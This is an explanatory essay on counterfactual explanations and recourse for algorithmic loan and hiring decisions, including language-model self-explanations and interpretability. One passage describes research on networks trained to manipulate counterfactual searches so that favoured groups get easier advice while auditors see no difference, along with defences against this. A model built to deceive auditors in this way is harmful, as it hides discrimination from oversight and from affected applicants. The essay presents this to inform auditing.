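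The general property behind this result is "counterfactual stability", which means that the outcome that occurred changes to another only if the other has become more probable relative to it. Oberst and Sontag prove that with only two outcomes, this implies monotonicity, which here means that a change that helps on average never hurts in any single draw. They acknowledge that no data could distinguish their mechanism from others that produce the same probabilities, even though monotonicity sounds reasonable.

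The Gumbel-max assumption would suit a bank that wanted to play down the effect of a change. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that when the method is applied to single tokens, the pieces of text a language model produces one at a time, it always makes the observed token more probable in the counterfactual. In our applicant's case, the model refuses the altered file 40 per cent of the time, but once we know that it refused the real one, the assumption raises this to 57 per cent.

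Two research groups independently applied the idea to language models. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024), Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about Captain Lyra. They changed her name to Maeve and generated the rest again with the same random numbers. The new story began almost identically, but soon diverged and ended happily instead of sadly. When they used new random numbers instead, the story diverged after only a few words.

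They also had the model invent 114 people and asked what each would have earned if they had been of the other sex. Most of the men would have earned the same or less if they had been women, and most of the women the same or more if they had been men, although the median incomes of the two groups were equal. So the method can reveal a bias that a comparison of groups would miss. An auditor could probably find such an average effect by changing the sex and drawing new random numbers many times, without any assumption about luck.

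Chatzi and colleagues know which random numbers were used because their software stores the state of the random number generator at each step, which takes little memory. Ravfogel and colleagues start from a finished text and infer which random numbers could have produced it. They used this method to test edits to a model. After an edit meant to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome, sentences about the museum often changed in other ways too, and 45 per cent of the counterfactual sentences still mentioned Paris. A bank that had stored nothing could also infer the random numbers from its texts, but only if it had access to the model's probabilities and assumed that the model's random choices follow the Gumbel method.

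If the bank stored the random numbers, it could rerun the altered file with the same number, but the answer would depend on how the software uses the numbers. Suppose the software draws a whole number from 1 to 100. One version always assigns the lowest numbers to refusal, so it refuses the real file on draws from 1 to 70 and the altered file on draws from 1 to 40. The decision changes on draws from 41 to 70, which make up 43 per cent of the refusals. Another version assigns the lowest numbers to the more probable outcome. It also refuses the real file on draws from 1 to 70, but it approves the altered file on draws from 1 to 60, so 86 per cent of the refusals become approvals.

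Both versions give every applicant the same chances. Oberst and Sontag make the same point with a four-outcome example. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that knowing the causal structure can narrow bounds like these, and here the code provides that knowledge. But it is hard to see why the order in which a programmer listed two outcomes should decide an applicant's complaint.

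### Whether the person would have got the loan by acting differently

"Would I have got the loan if I had looked for better pay last year?" is partly a question about the applicant's life. Even if the bank uses its deterministic three-term rule, it can't answer from the rule alone. Moving to a new employer for €40,000 would have reset the applicant's time in the job and led to another refusal, with a score of 5. If the old employer had matched the offer, the score would have been at least 6, and the bank would have approved the loan. To answer, the bank would need to know what the old employer would have done.

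Researchers describe such dependencies with structural equations. Each equation computes one fact about a person from the facts that cause it and a hidden remainder, meaning every cause the data leave out. For our applicant, time in the job depends on whether they stay, which depends on the outside offer and on hidden factors such as the employer's budget. To work out a counterfactual, researchers infer the hidden remainders from what actually happened, change the fact in question, and recompute everything that depends on it.

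*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that no amount or type of data can generally guarantee that such a calculation is right. The proof compares two invented models, each with three linked variables and a hidden number that is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to some maximum K. Whenever the first two variables are equal, one model sets the third to the hidden number and the other sets it to K minus the hidden number. Because every hidden number is equally likely, the two models produce identical data, even in experiments that set the variables directly.

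But the two models disagree about what would have happened to a person whose three values are 1, 0 and 0. In both models, that person's hidden number must have been 0. If the first variable had been 0 instead of 1, the third would have been 0 in one model and K in the other. If a loan depended on the third variable, one model would predict success and the other failure, and no evidence could show which was right.

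A real experiment would also leave our applicant unsure what would have happened to them. Suppose researchers encouraged thousands of similar employees to seek better pay, and 60 per cent of them got a raise from their old employer. The applicant would learn something useful from this, but not whether they would have been among the 60 per cent.

An exception to this result is that the bank doesn't need structural equations if the fact to be changed has no effect on any other fact about the person. Correcting a record is the clearest example. A duty to help people contest wrong data is therefore much easier to justify than a duty to guarantee that advice will work.

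Karimi and colleagues suggest replacing the guarantee with a probability. One of their methods assumes that the hidden remainders are simply added to the effects of the known causes and follow a bell curve, then averages over many equations that could fit the data. Another makes no assumption about the form of the equations and estimates the average result of an action for people who share the characteristics that the action doesn't affect. Both methods then select the easiest action that is expected to lead to approval with some margin for error.

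They tested the methods in a simulated world based on German credit data, where they knew the true equations and could check whether the advice worked. When a simple statistical model made the loan decisions, advice based on a single best guess at the equations worked for 19 or 41 per cent of people, depending on the kind of guess. The method that averages over equations worked for everyone, and the one based on similar people worked for 94 per cent. With more complex decision models, the single guesses worked for 80 to 94 per cent.

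The safer advice usually required larger changes. Our bank could similarly tell the applicant to aim for a higher income, €45,000. At that income, the score is 9 − 3 + 0 = 6 even if the applicant has just changed jobs, so the advice works whether or not the old employer matches the offer.

Both methods assume that the researchers already know which facts influence which, and that no hidden factor influences several of them at once. These are strong assumptions to make about people's careers and savings. But experiments can test an estimate for similar people, because it belongs to Pearl's level of intervention. Karimi and colleagues note that such an estimate may also be more appropriate than a calculation that holds the applicant's hidden factors fixed, if those factors may change between one loan application and the next.

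### Which part of the model made the difference

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often try to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then determining what each piece of it computes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested whether this leads to a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

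Researchers found 85 circuits in a neural network that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit could be read as a series of logical steps in an average of 536 ways. The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for parts of the network that might be carrying them out. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number.

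Whether an algorithm counts as an explanation of a network depends heavily on how strict the standard of fit is. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if researchers put no limits on how a network may encode information, then under mild conditions any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes much of the problem to overdetermination, where several pathways are each sufficient for the same result, and recommends more targeted experiments inside the network to tell them apart. Overdetermination could also occur with a written rule. If a bank refuses everyone with a missed payment and everyone without a permanent job, an applicant with both problems has two sufficient grounds for refusal, and removing only one would not change the decision.

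Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ from their toy networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the same problem in large networks, which contain so many possible circuits that some with little in common will produce nearly the same output. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), Yavuz found this kind of redundancy in three small language models. Yavuz overwrote the values of 12 neurons to change the models' answers to two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar.

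This worked in 28 cases, and in 17 of them the 12 neurons contained two separate groups, either of which was enough. Such alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's confidence in its answer was lower, but in only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz calls this comparison exploratory because the dividing line was chosen after some of the results were seen. If the pattern also holds for loans and job applications, borderline cases would be the most likely to have more than one valid explanation of the mechanism, and those are probably the cases people most want to dispute.

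More hopefully, researchers may be finding many descriptions of the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models that were copying sequences of text. The circuits looked different for text made of common tokens and text made of rare ones. But circuits found with one kind of text generally worked on the other, and in all but the smallest model, a shared core achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

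Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked what the problem would mean for the technical documentation that the AI Act requires from providers of high-risk systems. The study analysed one task in GPT-2 small, a small, old language model, using thousands of combinations of settings that a competent analyst might choose. A fixed procedure then turned each resulting circuit into a statement for the documentation. Pairs of combinations led to different statements 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour mainly in the model's early layers, while the next most common placed it mainly in the late layers. Under the strictest controls, the statements still differed 27 per cent of the time.

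The circuits also behaved differently from one another, so the hopeful reading doesn't seem to fit this case. We can't tell from one task in one small model how often the problem would arise in a current system. But an auditor given a single circuit by a provider couldn't tell whether another analyst would have found the same one.

None of this makes the system's decisions uncertain. All 85 circuits in the tiny network give the same outputs as the full network on the inputs tested, so what the network would output for one of those inputs doesn't depend on which circuit is the right explanation.

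### What a law can ask for

A law can require a statement of what a system would decide about a specified file. If the system involves chance, the law can require a statement of how a change to the file would alter the probability of a decision. The bank might write: "Our system refuses your application in 70 runs out of 100. If you had been in your job for two years, it would refuse in 40." Anyone with access to the system can check both numbers by running it again, and neither depends on an assumption about luck.

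The law can't sensibly require the bank to say whether this one refusal would have been an approval, because the answer is often a wide range of probabilities. A regulator could still allow the bank to say so when the lower bound is high enough. If the regulator required a lower bound of 95 per cent, the model would have to refuse our applicant's altered file in no more than about 3 runs out of 100.

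When a bank advises an applicant on what to do next, a law can require it to state which other facts it has assumed will stay the same. The law could also require an estimate of how often the advice works for similar people, together with the causal assumptions behind it. It can't require the bank to know how an applicant's life would have gone. But the bank can still make a promise, as Wachter and colleagues suggested. Such a promise doesn't require structural equations. If the bank promises a loan at €40,000 whether or not the applicant changes jobs, it bears the risk that the score will come to 5.

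Explanations of the model's internal mechanism are a poor basis for an individual's rights, at least with current methods. The Court of Justice's demand for the procedure and principles "actually applied" need not mean describing a circuit. The data the bank sent to the model, the instructions it gave and the cut-off it used are all on record, and they are the same whoever does the analysis. If a company still relies on a circuit, a regulator could ask it to list its assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how its conclusion would change if they were wrong. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) calls for the same from researchers who make causal claims.

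## How long and how widely a counterfactual stays true

"We would have approved you at €40,000" describes one decision by one version of the bank's system. If the bank keeps that version, the statement stays true, and someone who wants to contest the decision can still check it years later. But an applicant who spends a year getting a raise will probably face a newer version.

Suppose the bank has meanwhile raised its threshold from 6 points to 6.5. An income of €40,000 or three years in the job gives the applicant exactly 6, so an applicant who follows either piece of advice is now refused again. Only clearing the missed payment still works, because it brings the score to 7. The other two changes fail because the bank, as minimality requires, had suggested the smallest ones that would meet the old threshold.

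Most experiments on how long counterfactual advice stays valid date from before 2025. They use small models that process tabular data, in some cases covering 1,000 people or fewer. Research on language models is newer and is mostly about how their decisions change when the wording changes.

### Equally accurate models

A bank's decision boundary can change even if its data doesn't, because several models often predict repayment about equally well and the bank's choice among them can be close to arbitrary. Researchers call the existence of such equally good models model multiplicity. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, computed advice for one credit model and checked whether it would also satisfy others with similar error rates. Advice that asked for the smallest possible change generally worked for the other models less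 often than advice that steered people towards the profiles of real customers who paid on time.

One of their examples suggests why. An applicant had been 30 to 59 days late three times and more than 90 days late four times. A smallest-change method recommended being 30 to 59 days late twice instead of three times, and 60 to 89 days late twice instead of never. This worked for the model it was computed for, but it relied on a quirk that another model might not have. The more realistic method recommended no late payments at all. That is a much bigger change, but most credit models would probably score it favorably.

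In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) tested counterfactuals on models that differed as little as possible. They trained a neural network, computed counterfactuals for it, then trained 100 more networks, each with one random record removed from the training data. They trained another 100 on the full data with different random starting weights. The table shows the share of counterfactuals that failed on the new networks in three credit datasets. It also shows results for their proposed method, stable neighbour search, which looks near an existing counterfactual for a point where the network is confident and its output changes slowly.

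| Dataset | Method | Failed after removing one record | Failed after a new random start | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Smallest change | 41% | 56% | 1.33 |
| German credit | Stable neighbour | 0% | 7% | 3.40 |
| US home equity credit | Smallest change | 30% | 43% | 0.24 |
| US home equity credit | Stable neighbour | 0% | 0% | 1.71 |
| Taiwanese credit | Smallest change | 30% | 78% | 1.56 |
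| Taiwanese credit | Stable neighbour | 0% | 4% | 3.50 |

So the advice can work or fail depending on whether one unrelated person is in the bank's data. The highest failure rate was 94 per cent, on a medical dataset about seizures.

Asking for a bigger change doesn't reliably help. With an additive rule like our bank's, every extra point takes the applicant further from the boundary. But a neural network's boundary bends, so an applicant who moves away from one part of it may approach another. In five of the six datasets, the size of the recommended change explained 6 per cent or less of the variation in failure rates.

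### Retraining on new data

Banks also retrain their models because customers and the economy change. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, computed advice for models trained on American bail decisions from 1978, then trained the same types of model on decisions from 1980. Under the 1980 models, 97 to 98 per cent of the advice failed for logistic regression, a simple additive model, but almost none failed for the larger of two neural networks. Both of these models were at least 94 per cent accurate in both years.

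Between a German credit dataset and a later version that corrected coding errors, the failure rate ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. It varied that much even for a single type of model, depending on how the researchers had computed the advice. They also moved from school data in Jordan to school data in Kuwait, with about 125 pupils in each, but a change of country is a poor proxy for a routine update.

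The result for logistic regression complicates the case for requiring simple models, because a simple model makes counterfactuals easy to compute and check but doesn't keep them true over time.

Rawal and colleagues also derive a formula for the simplest case, in which a straight boundary moves outwards by a distance δ. They assume that the margins by which the advice clears the old boundary follow an exponential distribution, with many small margins and few large ones. If the average margin is 1/ρ, then:

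share of advice that fails = 1 − e^(−ρδ)

A shift as large as the average margin makes 63 per cent of the advice fail, and a shift half as large makes 39 per cent fail. If the advice has no margin, like our bank's €40,000, any outward shift makes it fail.

A bank can easily overlook that its counterfactuals have stopped working, because a changed model may still make nearly all the same predictions. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) compared small neural networks before and after eight kinds of change. Retraining a network on a random resample of the same data changed its prediction in only about 5 per cent of test cases, averaged over four datasets. But on the home equity credit data, only 52 per cent of counterfactuals computed by the method of Wachter and colleagues survived the average change. Nearest counterfactuals are more fragile because they lie right next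 to the model's decision boundary, while most applicants are far from it.

### Advice that too many people follow

An update can also invalidate advice because many people followed it. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) imagine an employer whose model has learned that good software engineers tend to have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The employer advises rejected applicants to get the degree or become more active. The degree teaches them something, so the next version of the model will probably still reward it. But some tools generate daily GitHub activity automatically. If many applicants use them, activity stops distinguishing good programmers from bad ones, and the retrained model ignores it.

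König and colleagues conclude that employers and lenders should recommend only changes that make people better qualified, not ones that just make them look better qualified. Even those changes can fail. In one constructed example, applicants who get a degree because the model rejected them are less qualified, on average, than those who already had one. Once these applicants make up a fifth of the training data, the new model rejects everyone with that profile.

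In a test based on college admissions data, the acceptance rate for people who had followed standard counterfactual advice dropped by nearly 80 per cent after retraining. The rate didn't change for people who had been advised only on causes of good grades. The researchers had deliberately made a sign of ability easier to change than a cause of it, so the test shows how badly counterfactual advice can fail but doesn't measure how often it fails.

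At our bank, a higher income makes a loan easier to repay, but time in the job may matter partly because it suggests a settled life. If many applicants stay in jobs they dislike just to qualify for loans, a third year in the job will become a weaker signal of one, and the bank may start giving fewer points for it.

When places are limited, advice can fail even if the model stays the same. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) describes people who compete for a scarce resource and receive advice such as raising their credit score by 50 points. They may do that and still miss out because their competitors improved too. The same can happen to job applicants when an employer has ten interview slots.

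### Different advice for similar people

Suppose a lender offers loans of up to €10,000 and secured loans of €20,000 or more, and refuses all requests in between. Applicants can change the amount they ask for by up to €6,000. The lender tells someone who asked for €14,900 to borrow €4,900 less, and someone who asked for €15,100 to borrow €4,900 more. Both pieces of advice are valid and minimal, but they send two nearly identical applicants in opposite directions.

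Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that no method can always avoid such jumps. Their theorem is about attributions, explanations that give each input a number. A counterfactual counts as one, since it can be written as the recommended change in each input. An attribution φ is "recourse sensitive" if, whenever a person with data x can reach a good enough outcome, it points towards one:

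φ(x) = α(y − x), for some α > 0 and some reachable y with a good enough outcome

An attribution φ is robust if it is continuous, meaning that it never jumps as x changes gradually. The theorem states that, for every non-trivial measure of a good enough outcome that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, there is a continuous model for which no attribution is both recourse sensitive and robust.

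The loan example illustrates the proof. Refused applicants who asked for less than €14,000 can succeed only by asking for less, so φ must be negative for them. Those who asked for more than €16,000 can succeed only by asking for more, so φ must be positive. Between the two amounts, either direction works. If φ changes continuously from negative to positive, it must be zero somewhere in between, where the explanation recommends no change to an applicant who has two ways of getting a loan. The lender must therefore either give advice that changes abruptly or give at least one applicant no advice.

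Not every model has this problem. If the approved inputs form a convex region, meaning that everything on a straight line between two approved inputs is also approved, each person has exactly one nearest approved input by ordinary straight-line distance, and it shifts gradually from person to person. Our bank's rule meets this condition, but Fokkema and colleagues point out that adding a single squared term to such a rule can bring the problem back.

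The theorem also doesn't cover sets of answers. The lender could tell both applicants that they can borrow either €10,000 or €20,000, and the contradiction would disappear. The theorem doesn't apply directly to application letters either, because words don't change gradually. It also concerns a single fixed model, so it doesn't imply that advice must expire. Where the two aims conflict, Fokkema and colleagues would prioritise recourse. That seems right, since if applicants' own advice works, they lose little when similar applicants hear something different.

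Advice can also change abruptly because the search for it was poor. Many programs start from the applicant's data and adjust it in small steps until no such step helps, so they may miss a much easier change elsewhere. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained networks to exploit this, developing each one together with a small, fixed alteration to the input. On the original data, the search found about equally demanding advice for both groups being compared. When they applied the alteration to the favoured group's data, the search found much less demanding advice. In their illustration, the alteration adds half a year to a man's age.

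The effect was largest on data about violent crime in American communities. Counterfactuals required an average change of 35.7 for communities with a Black majority and 35.3 for the others, so an auditor would have seen almost no difference. With the alteration, the average for the others fell to 1.8, a twentyfold reduction. The network was 80.9 per cent accurate, compared with 81.2 for an ordinary one. On German credit data, where the search could change only 7 inputs instead of 99, the alteration roughly halved the change required for men.

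A company could use this trick to hide discrimination, but auditors have defences. In one test, starting the search from a randomly altered input reduced the advantage to a factor of 1.2, although the network trained to beat this defence was only 75 per cent accurate. Using fewer inputs or a smaller model also helped. An exact search, which is possible for our bank's rule, should defeat the trick completely, because if an easy change exists when a man's age is off by half a year, the search will find nearly the same change at his true age.

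### Asking for more than the minimum

The bank could protect our applicant against updates by recommending a larger change. If it expects the threshold to rise to 6.5 at most, it can recommend an income of €42,500. If it also thinks that the points for each €10,000 of income might fall from 2 to 1.8, the safe figure is about €47,200. The raise the applicant needs then grows from €10,000 to €17,200, and the applicant has to earn the extra €7,200 because of changes that the bank may never make.

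Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, turned this idea into a method called ROAR. The lender sets a limit on how far each of the model's weights might move. The method finds the worst change within that limit, adjusts the advice to survive it, and repeats this until the advice settles. If w stands for the weights, δ for a permitted change in them and c for the cost to the applicant, the recommended profile x″ is:

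x″ = the x″ with the smallest value of [largest loss(f_{w+δ}(x″)) over all permitted δ] + λ·c(x, x″)

The loss is high when the changed model would probably refuse the applicant, and λ sets how much weight the applicant's effort gets. In a test on Californian small-business loans, 98 per cent of ROAR's advice still worked after a logistic regression model was retrained on data from a different period. The advice that required the least effort took half as much as ROAR's, but only 16 per cent of it still worked. ROAR did worse with a neural network on German credit data, where 22 per cent of its advice failed even on the current model.

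*Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) found that ROAR changed at least half of the inputs and sometimes recommended changes 30 times as large as those from the paper's own method. For one neural network, the average recommended change was larger than the difference between the two most dissimilar people in the data. An applicant can't act on advice to change that much, however long the advice stays valid.

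Newer methods are better. Kostrzewa and Zięba tested six robust methods, including a version of ROAR, on 200 changed models for each original network. These are some of their results for the home equity credit data:

| How the method chooses its advice | Advice that survived the average change | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual (Wachter and colleagues) | 52% | 0.44 |
| Survives small random changes to the weights (APΔS) | 95% | 0.36 |
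| Very likely to satisfy retrained models, judging by a sample of 32 (BetaRCE) | 98% | 0.92 |
| Similar profiles also get approval (RobX) | 100% | 0.96 |
| The same with a stricter standard | 100% | 1.37 |

The methods whose counterfactuals survived almost everything roughly doubled or tripled the distance from the original case. APΔS is a surprising exception. Its counterfactuals were both closer and far more durable than the nearest ones that the standard method found, so durable advice does not always require a larger change. But on a breast cancer dataset, 94 per cent of the counterfactuals from APΔS survived small changes to the model's weights, and only 11 per cent survived retraining from a new random start. A lender would have to test the method on its own models before relying on it.

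Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee that the advice will survive, or very probably survive, any change to the weights within a certain limit. This guarantee covers the changes that matter least, so it is less useful to a regulator than it sounds. In the tests by Kostrzewa and Zięba, such small changes altered about 1 per cent of predictions, compared with about 5 per cent for retraining on a resample. Two networks can make very similar predictions with very different weights. When the researchers widened the limit for APΔS enough to cover independently trained networks, the method found no advice in any of the cases they tried.

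*Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (Duell and Fan, 2026) instead bases its probabilistic guarantees on the predictions. Its method searches for profiles that the model would approve with high confidence and little uncertainty. A regulator who requires "robust" counterfactuals has to specify which changes they must remain valid under, whatever method is used.

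### Language models

Rewording an instruction can affect a language model much as retraining does. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) asked 15 models to judge 138 scenarios about the ordinary meaning of legal language, using nine versions of the question. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the model gave both possible judgements, depending on the version. This was a severe test, because some versions reversed the order of the answers or added a negation. But an employer that edits its instructions to the model could cause similar shifts without realising that earlier advice might no longer hold.

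Newer models may be less sensitive to rewording. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) gave five model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten moral scenarios in two wordings each. Every model reached the same verdict on both wordings in at least nine of the ten scenarios. Ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and the rewordings were milder than those in the legal test, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference is due to improvement in the models.

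Changing the form of the answer can have the same effect. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) asked language models to assess applications for jobs, credit and urgent care through ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings, and reports that the form of the answer had effects comparable to those of demographic bias. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) found that some paraphrases of the bank's question in a simulated loan task systematically shifted the decision about the same applicant.

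The applicant's own wording can also matter, as in the test on consumer complaints. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) found that signs of race, gender and age in people's writing consistently influenced models' answers about matters such as salaries and government benefits. So "€40,000 would have been enough" may be true of one applicant's letter but false of another letter with the same facts.

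These shifts are most likely in borderline cases. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) ran each scenario repeatedly to see how mixed a model's verdicts were, then altered the scenario. Mixed verdicts flipped more often, while decisive ones remained stable. If loan decisions behave the same way, nearest counterfactuals are especially fragile because they are borderline by design.

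A bank could therefore recommend a change only if the model approves the altered file in, say, 95 runs out of 100 and under several wordings of the instructions. RobX does something similar for small models by testing profiles close to the recommended one. It is unclear whether such testing would protect applicants when the provider replaces the model, because there seems to be little research on how often a new version reverses individual decisions. Even a change of settings can matter. In the study of moral scenarios, changing a person's demographic group changed DeepSeek-V3.1's verdict in three cases out of ten, but in one out of ten when step-by-step reasoning was switched on.

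### Honouring the advice

Robust advice requires the applicant to do more, so that the advice still holds after the bank updates its model. If the bank instead promises to honour its advice, as Wachter and colleagues proposed, the bank bears the burden of its own updates. Rawal and colleagues consider lenders' ability to keep such promises critical, both for the people affected and for the lenders' credibility. In 2020, Pawelczyk and colleagues knew of no legal framework for advice that an update had made harder to follow.

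Suppose our bank promises the applicant a loan at €40,000. If the threshold then rises to 6.5, the bank still has to lend to someone with only 6 points. The cost is small because the applicant is only half a point short and the bank considered 6 points good enough when it made the promise. The bank also knows how many such letters it has sent, so it can estimate its total risk.

The promise has to last as long as the advice takes to follow. A one-year promise may be long enough for an applicant who needs a raise, but not for one who needs two more years in the job. Longer promises are riskier for the bank, which might reasonably refuse to make one for five years. An employer with ten interview slots can't promise an interview to everyone who follows its advice.

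The bank also needs to protect itself against other changes, such as a new missed payment. It can list the conditions if it uses a three-term rule. But if a language model assesses letters, the applicant's next letter will differ from the last in many ways, any of which might affect the model's output. The bank would have to promise a loan on a few stated conditions, regardless of that output. A simple rule would then have replaced the language model for that applicant, and it would no longer matter if the provider had withdrawn the old version.

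Lenders might respond to such a duty by requiring more of applicants. Our bank, for example, might promise a loan only at €50,000, to be safe. *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (Olckers and Walsh, 2023) shows in a theoretical model that recourse can harm applicants. A lender that can offer recourse may do so instead of approving some people outright, and may also raise its requirements.

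A regulator could make this visible by requiring the bank to state both the income that would have changed the decision and the income at which it promises a loan. If these are €40,000 and €45,000, the applicant can see that the bank is asking for an extra €5,000 to cover its own uncertainty, and can compare that margin with other banks'. The promise also gives the bank a reason to recommend changes that really make people better borrowers, because it will have to lend to everyone who follows its advice.

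## Whether general-purpose models can say what would change their answers

A bank can get a counterfactual from a language model at almost no cost by asking for one. The bank adds a question to its prompt, such as "What would have had to be different for you to approve this loan?", and copies the reply into its letter. Such a reply is a self-explanation, a model's account of its own decision. Researchers can test it like any other counterfactual.

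### Locating the decision boundary

Mayne and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, on three small tasks. The models predicted income from age and education, judged from four inputs whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and judged from another four whether a patient had heart disease. The researchers had each model decide every possible combination of inputs, at most 1,936 per task, so they knew exactly where its decision boundary ran. They then asked the model to change each case so that its own decision would flip.

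To measure how far a valid answer overshoots, they use the excess distance. If x is the original case, x′ the model's suggestion and x* the nearest case that really flips the decision, then:

excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

The distance d divides the change in each input by that input's full range and averages the results, so it runs from 0 to 1. Suppose our bank's applicants have incomes of up to €100,000, up to ten missed payments and up to 20 years in the job. Raising our applicant's income from €30,000 to €40,000 changes income by a tenth of its range and leaves the other two inputs the same, for a distance of 0.033. If a model suggested €80,000 instead, the distance would be 0.167 and the excess 0.133.

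When the request didn't mention the size of the change, o3's counterfactuals were valid every time. But they overshot the necessary change by an average of 0.16 on the income task (equivalent to about 25 extra years of age), 0.42 on houses and 0.50 on heart disease. When o3 had to push a house above the price threshold, 46 per cent of the time it proposed the largest house in the data, with four floors and 10,000 square feet. A bank could similarly give every refused applicant the same valid counterfactual, that a millionaire with a spotless record would have got the loan.

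When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, the models often proposed changes too small to flip the decision. Average validity on the income task fell from 97 to 36 per cent. The valid answers from o3 now overshot by only 0.01 to 0.02, but most of its answers on that task didn't flip the decision. Averaged over all models and tasks, 15 per cent of answers were the nearest counterfactual, and no model exceeded 32 per cent on any task. A bank that asked a model for the smallest change and passed on the answer would often give applicants false information.

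Mayne and colleagues looked for innocent explanations for these failures but found little support for them. To check whether the boundary moved when the wording changed, they put the income question to Llama 3.3 70B in 50 wordings, and 91.4 per cent of its failed counterfactuals failed under all of them. They also checked whether the models could work out distances. Given four houses, the reasoning models picked the one closest to a fifth at least 98 per cent of the time. Wording the request for a counterfactual in 20 different ways didn't help Llama either.

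The models may be bad at predicting their own decisions. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of the reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 70B produced on the house task and found none in which the model explicitly tried to predict its own decision. The texts often referred to the decision boundary of some external model. A six-step plan that told the model to predict its own decision raised validity only from 21 to 23 per cent. Mayne and colleagues point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting how it would answer in a separate conversation.

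### Rewriting a text until the answer changes

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, had seven open models rewrite texts from six datasets. One dataset contained 70 hypothetical decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. Five models produced valid counterfactuals for these decisions 84 to 90 per cent of the time. On school mathematics, six models did so less than 10 per cent of the time. After a Llama model correctly answered 16 to one problem, the researchers asked it to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, and the model itself answered 26.

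The result also depended on whether the earlier exchange was still in the conversation when the model judged its own rewrite. For one Mistral model, validity on the mathematics problems was 0 per cent in a fresh conversation and 86 per cent in the old one. For Llama 3.3 70B, validity on the decisions about people fell from 90 per cent in a fresh conversation to 77 per cent in the old one. A bank that tests a counterfactual by asking a follow-up question can therefore get a very misleading result. The bank should run its test in a new conversation, because an applicant who reapplies will be assessed in a new conversation.

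Kalyvas and colleagues are more optimistic, at least about large models. They had ten open models rewrite film reviews to change whether the model classified them as positive, and pairs of sentences to change whether it classified one as following from the other. The share of successful rewrites rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. The trend has to level off, because the models ranged from about 1 billion parameters to more than 70 billion, and six doublings at that rate already add 72 points to a share that can't exceed 100%. Larger models also changed more of the words that human annotators had marked as important evidence.

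However, counterfactuals that look better can be less accurate. When Kalyvas and colleagues told the models to identify the key evidence before editing it, the edits became smaller and matched the human annotations more closely, but they changed the decision less often. A regulator who judged explanations by reading them might well prefer the less accurate ones.

### Predicting a model from its explanation

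Most self-explanations give reasons rather than naming a changed input, but a reader may be able to use those reasons to predict what the model would decide in a similar case. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It used 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and staff turnover. In most datasets, the paired cases differed in at most two features. Five other language models received the tested model's decision in one case and predicted its decision in the other, once with the explanation and once without it.

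The normalised simulatability gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Explanations raised prediction accuracy for GPT-5.2 from 72.5 to 82.05 per cent, eliminating about 35 per cent of the errors. Across the 18 models, the reduction in errors ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because a model's answers vary between runs. For Qwen3-32B, where explanations eliminated 36 per cent of the errors, this variation would have limited even a perfect predictor to 78 per cent accuracy.

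The researchers also replaced each explanation with one by an unrelated model that had reached the same decision. The model's own explanations produced a larger gain, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This suggests that they contain a little information that an outsider couldn't guess from the decision.

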